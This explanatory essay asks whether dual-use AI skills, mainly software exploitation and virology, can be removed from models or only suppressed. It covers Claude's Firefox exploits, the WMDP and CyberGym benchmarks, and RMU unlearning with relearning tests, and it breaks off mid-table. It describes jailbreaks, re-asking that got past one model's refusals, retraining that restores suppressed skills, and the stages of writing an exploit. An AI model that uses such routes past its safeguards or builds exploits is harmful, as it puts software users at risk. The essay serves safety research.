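# Can Dual-Use Skills Be Removed from an AI Model, or Only Suppressed?

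## What it would mean to remove a skill from a model

A dual-use skill is an ability that helps with both legitimate and harmful work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples in its research summary *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Knowledge of virology can help a researcher create a vaccine or help someone else design a pathogen, and knowledge of computer security can help people repair software or break into it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn many such skills from their training text and code.

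A developer can try to remove a dual-use skill from a model, or leave it in and try to stop the model from showing it. The model's behavior often looks the same either way. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. No labelled block of those numbers holds "virology" or "hacking", so nobody can confirm that a skill is gone just by looking at the numbers.

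### One software flaw, four tasks

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the source code of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Within two weeks, the model found 22 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. One of the 22 is catalogued as CVE-2026-2796.

This flaw was in the part of Firefox that runs WebAssembly, a format for compiled code inside web pages. Pieces of WebAssembly code can pass functions to one another, and each piece declares what type of value it expects, such as a number or a reference to an object in memory. Firefox normally checks that these declarations match, or converts the values as they are passed. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trace the flaw to a shortcut that unwrapped one unusual kind of wrapped function without checking its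 type. As a result, one piece of code could pass a plain number that another treated as a location in memory.

Finding the flaw meant reading a lot of code and looking for such gaps. The whole search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports. An attacker would read the same files in the same way.

Next, somebody has to prove that the flaw matters. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted reports that came with minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and candidate patches. For CVE-2026-2796, Ben Asher and colleagues published a harmless demonstration, a short program that returns 1337 in the flawed Firefox 147 and 0 in a repaired version. Attackers need this step too, because a flaw that nobody can trigger is useless to them.

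The next step is to write an exploit, which is working code that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude the reported flaws and a virtual machine, and asked it to read a secret file and write a copy elsewhere, which Firefox's JavaScript engine should never allow. After about 350 attempts, costing roughly $4,000, the model had succeeded with two flaws. Both exploits worked only in a stripped-down test setting without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from flaws of this kind. More important for dual use, the model started from the crashing test case in the bug report, which the researchers estimated accounted for 95% of the work on the exploit's first two building blocks.

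The last task is to patch the flaw, which Mozilla (2026) lists as high-impact and fixed in Firefox 148, released on February 24. Claude can draft patches too, and Anthropic's tools for checking them test whether the original bug still triggers and whether the program otherwise still works. The first check requires a way to trigger the bug, so the defender needs the proof again.

Attackers and defenders therefore both need to find flaws and prove they are real, though it is mainly attackers who then write exploits and mainly defenders who write patches. Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and for a while this gap seemed to help, but it closed fast. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026)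 write that the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks concerned them most and was a primary reason for holding it back from general release.

### Knowing, being able, being willing

A developer who wants a model to write fewer exploits could change what knowledge it contains, what it can do, or what it will do when asked.

Knowledge here means facts, such as how WebAssembly declares its types or which kinds of flaw turn up in browsers. Ability means using those facts over a long job, which involves reading unfamiliar code, making a plan, testing it, and starting again when it fails. A model can have the knowledge without the ability. Ben Asher and colleagues ran the exploit experiment on five Claude models other than Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. They are unsure why, but they suspect that Opus 4.6 did better because it was more persistent and better at programming,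 neither of which is security knowledge.

A model's willingness to use a skill is also distinct from the skill itself. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading American models. TechInformed reports that the agencies tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, while the public gets them with the safeguards on. A customer may therefore be refused an exploit that an evaluator can get from the same weights.

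*Removal* means changing or training a model so that it lacks a skill and regains it about as slowly as a model that never learned it would acquire it. *Suppression* means keeping a skill from showing in a model's answers while the model still has it. *Selective suppression* withholds the skill for some tasks or users and leaves it available for others. For example, a service might patch Firefox flaws for everyone but write exploits only for vetted security teams.

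Most current safeguards suppress a skill without removing it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. As Anthropic says of its own safeguards, neither method changes the knowledge stored in the model. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can work because that knowledge is still there.

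### Why a low score cannot settle it

A model may fail every question on a subject because it never learned the subject. It could also get the same score because it learned the subject but later training stopped it from producing the answers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the unwanted skill. They trained a second model, which they called the oracle, on only the English text to show what a model that had never seen Korean looks like. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until almost no difference remained, so that it appeared from its answers to have lost its Korean.

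The researchers then trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A third network, which had started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Since all three had behaved alike before the Korean training, the formerly bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its old weights. An arithmetic version of the experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skill, showed the same pattern.

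This procedure, called the relearning test, involves training a model on a little of the removed material and measuring how quickly the skill returns. The oracle is essential because a capable model learns most things quickly, so a fast return proves little unless we know how fast a model without the earlier exposure would have learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, criticize earlier studies for counting training steps without a reliable baseline. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, comparison with the oracle gave opposite results in two experiments. After brief retraining, every treated model produced less of the forgotten class than the oracle did in the experiment with handwritten digits, but more in the one with photographs of celebrities.

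Deeb and Roger propose a stricter standard for facts. They consider facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the other answer been true. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights, and U the removal procedure, the standard is I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

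Nobody can directly compute how much information remains in a real model's weights, so researchers estimate it. In one study, they took a set of unrelated facts that a model should have lost, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning one of these facts doesn't help with another, so any answers the model recovered must still have been in its weights. For facts learned in the original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the earlier accuracy for every removal method they tested.

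A skill does not divide neatly into independent parts. Practice at finding one flaw helps with finding the next, so retraining could teach the skill it was supposed to uncover. Comparison with an oracle remains the better test for skills, but it has two problems. An oracle requires a second training run from scratch, which is cheap at 100 million parameters but which Anthropic calls prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Also, some methods are designed to make retraining slow, and a model treated with one of them might appear to have lost the information while still containing it.

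### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge relies on one set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions in the current version: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Older accounts give 4,157, the number in the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. In April 2024 the makers dropped some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little dual-use potential, according to project notes mirrored on Ecosyste.ms.

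Each question offers four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote them about material that leads up to that knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it, and left out anything they thought too sensitive to publish.

Results on the benchmark show the problem with low scores. Li and colleagues brought scores down close to guessing with unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge. An automated jailbreak failed to recover the answers, but training on cybersecurity text restored the cybersecurity score.

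A second problem is that, for hacking, WMDP measures at most a small part of the skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack. Some of the cybersecurity questions require skill, including 300 on reviewing a piece of code, but all of them are multiple choice with four options, which is nothing like making 350 attempts to hack a browser. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap between Kimi K3 and the best models less to basic security knowledge than to reliable work over long operations.

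When the experts screened the WMDP questions for sensitive information, most of their concerns were about biology and chemistry, and they withheld 122 biology questions. This suggests that single facts in biology can be dangerous to publish. In cybersecurity, the danger comes more from what a model can do with facts already in textbooks.

### Where a developer can intervene

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that limiting what a model can be made to do should be a separate goal from giving it good values. They sort the available methods by whether they act on the training data, the model's weights, or the system around the model.

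Developers can leave the material that teaches a skill out of the training data before training starts. In principle this counts as full removal, because the model never learns the skill. But the developer has to identify nearly all of that material, and a strong model may use the harmless text that remains to work out some of what was left out.

Methods that change the weights, such as refusal training and unlearning, are usually applied after the model has learned the skill. They can start from an incomplete sample of the unwanted material, which makes them far more practical than filtering all of it out of the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues find that training on examples of good behaviour mostly suppresses a skill, and that even methods meant to remove it may leave traces that later re-emerge.

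System-level controls, such as monitoring and filters on requests and answers, don't change the model, so they can only suppress a skill. They also suit selective suppression, since a filter can apply to one customer and not another.

Siddiqui and colleagues want limits that hold in every context, and their example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. Such limits suit the pathogen case much better than the Firefox flaw, where the same request for a proof may come from Mozilla or from a thief. The paper lists dual use among its unsolved problems. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making a skill harder to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources, in reply to the objection that knowledge is too interconnected for removal ever to work. They recommend using all the layers together.

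### Open-weight and hosted models

The available layers depend on how the developer releases the model. Users of a hosted model send requests to a service run by the developer or a cloud provider and have no access to the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. The benefits include privacy, low cost and research that needs access to the weights.

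Releasing a model's weights also prevents the developer from using most methods of suppression. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans among the measures that depend on controlling access. Refusal training stays in the released weights, but users can often undo it easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's security tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

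Anyone with an open-weight model and some suitable text can therefore use the relearning test as an attack to recover the skill. Outsiders can do the same to a hosted model only if its developer sells retraining as a service, and even then the developer can check or modify the retrained model before serving it.

Open-weight models already have considerable dual-use skills. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed on security tasks like hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Kimi K3 was still significantly below the most recent leading models in the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits during the tests, and Moonshot has since published the weights.

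## Why skill at finding software flaws comes with skill at programming

Programming and finding security flaws seem to rely on mostly the same abilities. This overlap between a dual-use skill and general abilities, called entanglement, is the main technical reason to doubt that anyone can build a model that programs well but cannot hack. Such a model would make open-weight releases much less worrying.

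### What debugging has in common with hunting for flaws

Suppose a program receives a user name over the network and copies it into a 64-byte block of memory. The program rejects names longer than 64 bytes and adds a zero byte to mark the end of each name it copies. A name of exactly 64 bytes passes the check, so the zero is written to the 65th byte, which belongs to another part of the program.

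A developer debugging this code starts with a complaint, such as that the program occasionally crashes for people with long names. She reads the code, follows what happens to names of different lengths, and looks for where the program stops doing what its author intended. Somebody hunting for vulnerabilities has no complaint, but otherwise does the same work and ends up at the same line. The repair is to reject names of 64 bytes as well. Anyone who understands the flaw well enough to make that change also knows what length of name will trigger it.

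A model that learns to debug has to learn to read code, track what it does and notice where it does something the programmer didn't intend. These skills are most of what the model needs to find vulnerabilities, and damaging any of them would make it a worse programmer. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it let all users of Claude Opus 5 search source code for flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026) calls finding bugs "a core part of the secure software development lifecycle".

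The two skills don't overlap completely, though. A bug becomes a vulnerability only if an attacker can choose the input and gain something from the error, and many good programmers never learn to think about this. They may not know what that 65th byte usually holds or what an attacker could do by changing it. Also, a model doesn't necessarily use the same weights for two tasks that look alike to people.

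The argument therefore needs evidence. If it is right, a model that improves at programming without any security training should also get better at finding flaws. A developer who tries to reduce that skill should find that either programming ability also falls or the skill barely declines.

### Rebuilding a skill from harmless knowledge

Even if a developer managed to delete only the security-specific material, such as descriptions of common flaws and accounts of past attacks, the model might work the skill out again from the harmless knowledge it keeps. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and gives the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts.

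To find the 64-byte flaw, a model would need only three facts: computers count from zero, text in some programming languages ends with a zero byte, and writing past the end of a block changes whatever comes next. An introductory programming course teaches all three. A model could lose the term "buffer overflow", the usual name for this kind of flaw, and still work out that a 64-byte name causes trouble.

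This kind of recovery needs no retraining, so the relearning test could miss it. An oracle trained on no security writing might still find flaws if it was excellent at programming. A removal method could therefore match the oracle perfectly and leave a model that still finds flaws in browsers.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that no longer understands vulnerabilities in detail may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. A coding assistant could then write less secure programs. The deletion would hurt ordinary customers, while a determined attacker could still recover the skill one step at a time.

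Their paper surveys open problems, so it gives reasons to expect recombination but does not measure how often it happens. The frequency presumably depends on the model. A weak model that has lost the relevant facts will probably not rederive them, but one that can work on a problem for hours might.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the attempt to lower one skill

Anthropic has tried to separate the two skills. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them more than its other abilities, but it did not describe the method. It called Opus 4.7 a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering.

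One measure of the result is CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks. In each task, the model must reproduce a known flaw in an open-source program from a general description of the flaw. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first attempt in 73.1% of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview in 83.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.7 listed Opus 4.6 at 73.8%.

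The ten-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview does not measure the effect of the reduction, because Opus 4.6 trailed Mythos Preview by nine points and Anthropic had announced no such effort for that model. Mythos Preview was much stronger all round. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%.

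The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more useful. Opus 4.7 was better at programming but scored 0.7 points lower on CyberGym, as would be expected if the reduction had partly worked. However, that difference amounts to about ten tasks and could easily be chance.

The baseline is also somewhat uncertain. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives 67% as the earlier CyberGym score that Mythos Preview improved on. If that score was for Opus 4.6, Anthropic probably changed how it ran the test before publishing the 73.8% figure. Opus 4.7 would have gained six points over a baseline of 67%.

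CyberGym was also becoming too easy to show differences between the best models, so Anthropic later stopped using it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that tests on which models scored near the maximum had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Similarly, Opus 4.7 was ten points behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but in the Firefox experiment it produced a full exploit in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

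If the reduction did hold Opus 4.7 back, Opus 4.8 soon recovered some of the lost performance. Released at the end of May, it scored 78.8% on CyberGym and produced full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts. But Anthropic rated the two models roughly equal on a harder test, in which the model has to find flaws without a description. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8 as well.

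### Claude Opus 5 and the missing security exercises

Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, 2026, is a better test of entanglement because Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and attributes whatever skill it has at them to general improvements. But leaving out security exercises is a much weaker step than leaving out security writing. Opus 5 still learned from public internet text, which is full of bug reports and accounts of past attacks.

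Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model for security work at the time. All the results below are from tests with the safeguards off.

| Test | Result counted | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
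| Firefox 147 | Complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench | Attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is the only one of these tests that starts with a search for flaws with no hint of where one might be. Anthropic built it from about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects, and the model gets a fully patched program. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error, more as it gains control over what the program writes and where, and a maximum of 1.0 for taking control of which instructions the program runs next.

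Opus 5 caused at least a crash in twice as large a share of targets as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had not set out to teach the skill. This is what the entanglement argument predicts. Anthropic gives the same explanation for the security skills of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model. According to gentic.news, AISI also interpreted its tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as evidence that attack skills emerge from general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

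OpenAI built a specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on top of GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives CyberGym scores of 85.6% for the specialised model and 81.8% for the ordinary one. So the general model already had most of the skill that CyberGym measures, though a score that high leaves little room for specialisation to improve it.

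The near-tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 deserves some caution for the same reason. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, so three strong models were within four points of one another. The remaining fifth of the targets may be very hard for any of them. A crash alone also counts as a find, so the near-tie doesn't show that the models are equally good at recognising which flaws matter.

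### Where finding and exploiting come apart

Opus 5, however, completed only 4 OSS-Fuzz exploits, while Mythos 5 completed 13. These totals are too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but Opus 5 also did worse in the larger tests, which show roughly where it fell behind.

In ExploitBench, the model gets a version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and a patch for one of 41 known flaws. It must build an exploit with V8's usual defences switched on. The benchmark divides this task into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. When the test software prompted the models to keep trying, Opus 5 achieved an average of 10.14 capabilities and Mythos 5 achieved 10.80, but the gap in complete exploits was much wider.

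The Firefox test shows this even more clearly. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 finished the exploit in only 52.4%, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. The test supplies the crashes in advance, so it is strange that Anthropic takes the similar rates of partial progress as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities. Those rates show that Opus 5 can start to exploit a known crash but has trouble with the later steps.

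How models compare also depends on how long they have to work. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 869 known flaws that a model has to turn into working attacks. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 stays close to Mythos 5 on this benchmark with two hours per attempt but falls behind with six.

A likely reason is that ordinary programming gives little practice in the late stages of an exploit. In the example of the 64-byte name, an attacker has to find out what the 65th byte controls, arrange for something useful to be there, and turn a one-byte change into control over a larger piece of memory. Modern systems also place programs at random addresses, so the attacker has to find out where things are. The developer repairing the program can ignore all this because her fix is the same whatever the byte controls.

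If this is right, the ability to write exploits is less closely tied to programming than the ability to find flaws is, so a developer would have a better chance of removing it. Exploit writing and programming would still overlap a good deal. Opus 4.8 completed 22 Firefox exploits and Opus 5 completed 131, again without deliberate security training.

Tests by AISI complicate the picture further. It ran an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish:

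- In "The Last Ones", an attack on a company network, Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- "Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.
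- "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 failed, though it got further on average than Mythos 5.

AISI concluded that the three models are similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they are inside. The disadvantage in building exploits mostly disappeared. This makes sense because AISI's test networks have outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get a long way by planning well and keeping track of what has worked, without inventing a new attack on a browser. A model that lags at writing browser exploits can therefore still be good at attacking networks like these. The results are weaker evidence about well-guarded networks, because the test networks have no active defenders.

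### Whether the missing training caused the gap

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploits as deliberate, a result of avoiding offensive training. The scores can't establish whether that is true.

This comparison is at least fairer than the one between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about equally capable overall. Anthropic later scored them at 160.73 and 159.46 on its internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The margins of error were far wider than the difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) claims that Opus 5 had the best results of any model on some tests of coding and office work, but places it behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. General weakness is therefore a poor explanation for the missing exploits.

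Still, the models differ in other ways. Opus 5 sells for half the price of Fable 5, which is the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so Anthropic may well have built Opus 5 differently. Two models can have the same average score and very different strengths. A proper test would need two versions of Opus 5 that differed only in whether their training included security tasks.

Even if such a test confirmed that the missing training caused the gap, the developer would not have removed the skill, since Opus 5 wrote 131 working Firefox exploits. These results also don't show how quickly Opus 5 would catch up with Mythos 5 if somebody trained it on exploits. It could be very quickly, because Opus 5 already completes most of the early stages.

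The gap between the two product lines did not last long. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the next Mythos model, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two months after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation reported there.

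How to interpret this depends on whether Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 on security tasks. If it left them out again, general progress alone was enough to close the gap, and withholding such tasks delays the skill by a few months at most. If it included them, the split in Opus 5 may have been a real effect of training that Anthropic chose not to repeat. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

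Other models from that autumn also show no sign of a split between skill at programming and skill at finding flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, reports that this mid-range model beat Anthropic's flagship on a coding test. It was also the first Sonnet to carry the cyber restrictions that Anthropic had previously reserved for its best models. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased, top-end research model that found serious flaws in widely used software and built five multi-step attacks. One runs an attacker's code in Chrome after a single click, and another does so in Linux without a click.

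### Why virology may be easier to separate

Specialised virology looks like a better candidate for removal than skill at finding software flaws. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as typically confined to a small part of a model's parameters, while capabilities combine many pieces of knowledge and are spread more widely. Finding software flaws is mostly a capability. Dangerous virology depends more on particular facts, such as how a given change affects a given virus.

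A model can't easily work out the effect of a mutation by reasoning, because the effect depends on a living system that nobody fully understands. Somebody had to discover it in a laboratory, and a model that never read the result would mostly be guessing. By contrast, anyone who knows the rules of the programming language can work out the effect of a 64-byte name. A model also needs very few specialised biology facts to write software or answer everyday medical questions. Filtering specialised biology text out of the training data therefore looks more promising than filtering out code.

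However, the contrast is only one of degree. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one method of making a dangerous chemical might work out another, and something similar could happen with parts of biology. Biology scores also rise as models improve in general. On Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological skills, Opus 5 improved significantly on Opus 4.8 and performed about as well as Mythos 5, much as it did at finding software flaws.

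Some of those tests depend more on analysing data than on remembering facts. One involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, and another involves predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will still package their contents. A model without the specialised facts might still do well on this sort of work if a virologist supplied the data.

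## Unlearning: training a finished model to forget

Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, when starting over without the dangerous material would cost far too much. Unlearning, the most studied way to fix a finished model, is meant to make it worse at one subject without affecting its other abilities.

### The forget set and the retain set

The developer first collects two bodies of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Training then lowers a combined loss, a number that measures how far the model still is from what the developer wants:

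L = F + αR

F is large while the model still handles the forget set well, and R is large if the model has changed too much on the retain set. The developer chooses α to set the trade-off between the two. A smaller α makes the model forget more but also lose more of its general ability.

The simplest choice for F is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse, rather than better, at predicting the next word of the texts in the forget set. Predictions can always get worse, so this can continue until the model is useless.

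The forget set doesn't have to cover the whole subject. Li and colleagues, who made the WMDP benchmark, trained on a sample of related text and never on the benchmark's questions, because they wanted the forgetting to spread to the rest of the subject. But the two sets still have to mark where the subject ends, which is hard for a dual-use skill. A description of the 64-byte flaw, for example, could go in either set.

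For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers that the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for terms from offensive security, had a language model rate each passage for detailed attack content, and kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10. They also built matching retain sets of general biology and ordinary programming text, but used Wikipedia articles instead. Unlearning worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, since similar text could teach the model the lost material again. So the text that would have marked the boundary most precisely was also the most likely to undo the forgetting, as one would expect if the skills are entangled.

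They left chemistry alone, because they were unsure that the benefit would be worth the damage to general ability.

### How RMU works

In 2024 they introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which is still a standard baseline for newer methods. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU works on the activations of one layer rather than on the model's answers.

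Its forget term is

F = average over forget texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖h′(t) − c·u‖²

and its retain term is

R = average over retain texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖²

Here t runs over the n tokens of a text. The vector h′(t) holds the activations of the model being changed, and h(t) holds those of a frozen copy of the original at the same layer. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that is picked before training and stays fixed. The number c sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

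The retain term is zero if the model processes Wikipedia exactly as it did before. The forget term would be zero if every token of hacking text produced the same activations, c·u, in which case the later layers would get no information about the text.

An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that a random direction did just as well, because the effect came from making the activations on dangerous text too large for the later layers to process.

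RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which makes it cheap. To remove two subjects, the training alternates between them.

### The results in 2024

Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open-weight models. They checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. A model that guessed would score about 25% on each test.

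| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU did much better than earlier methods. On Zephyr-7B, a method called SCRUB left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points. It also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU lowered it only to 7.10. Zephyr's score on the WMDP chemistry questions, which RMU had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%. The biology result also held on the 122 questions withheld from publication.

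The cybersecurity result is less impressive than it looks because these models had little hacking knowledge to begin with. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored only 19 points above guessing in cybersecurity, compared with 39 in biology.

### Why the low scores misled

Li and colleagues had some reason to think the knowledge was gone. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer directly from a model's activations, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing. The automated jailbreak overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it was still getting gibberish from the treated model.

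We would also expect both results if the knowledge were still there but scrambled on its way through the model. Li and colleagues suggested that because RMU changes only three layers, it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

When they retrained an RMU-treated Mistral-7B, its cybersecurity score recovered, but they had no oracle to compare it with, so some of the recovery could have been new learning. Rathi and Radford (2026) made a better comparison in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, some on ordinary educational web text and some on the same text with medical material filtered out. The filtered models serve as approximate oracles because they saw little or no medicine. Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models and an RMU-treated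 one on medical papers, and measured how much text each needed to predict such papers as well as an ordinary model does.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed

- 1.5 times fewer tokens than a model trained without the documents that a classifier had labelled medical
- 3 times fewer than a model that could see individual medical tokens in training but did not learn to predict them
- 13 times fewer than a model from which those tokens were hidden altogether.

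The RMU model started out much worse at medical text than the filtered models, then improved steeply almost at once. A test of its initial answers would therefore have ranked it the safest of the group, although it recovered the fastest.

The factor of 1.5 is small, probably because a model trained without medical documents still learns some medicine from passages in other documents. The factor of 13 better indicates how much knowledge RMU leaves in the model, and by the definition used here, RMU suppresses that knowledge rather than removing it.

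The gap also grew with scale. Larger models of every kind needed less retraining relative to their original training, but the decline was steeper for RMU. The trend may not continue up to models hundreds of times larger, but if it does, unlearning on a frontier model would take proportionally less retraining to undo. Rathi and Radford describe RMU as at or near the best trade-off between effectiveness and robustness among unlearning methods, so another existing method would probably not have done much better.

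The study has two limitations. Medicine depends more on facts than hacking does, and the models were too small to have any interesting skill at finding flaws.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models, whose developer can apply unlearning again after any retraining. For these models, resisting jailbreaks has some value even if the knowledge is still present.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

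Overall losses on MMLU were small, but a few subjects had large losses. On Yi-34B, the score in computer security fell from 84% to 46%, and the score in virology fell from 57% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. These are ordinary exam questions that a student or a hospital could have good reason to ask. Scores fell much less in less closely related subjects, from 63% to 57% in college computer science and from 89% to 84% in college biology.

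An average over 57 subjects barely registers the loss of two. Someone who uses the model for security work would notice straight away.

Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark, *ConceptGuard*, to measure this damage. They object that most unlearning tests take the forget set and the retain set from separate material, so a method can pass by wiping out a whole topic. ConceptGuard has 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, and each pair has a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. Cybersecurity is the most common concept, with 302 pairs. The harmful answers come from an existing dataset of unsafe GPT-3.5 responses, and GPT-5 wrote the harmless counterparts.

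Kale and Harris first trained each model on both halves of the pairs, then used one of four unlearning methods to make it forget the harmful half. Another AI model judged how helpful the answers to harmless questions were and how harmful the answers to harmful ones were. The separation score is the first number minus the second. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
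|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
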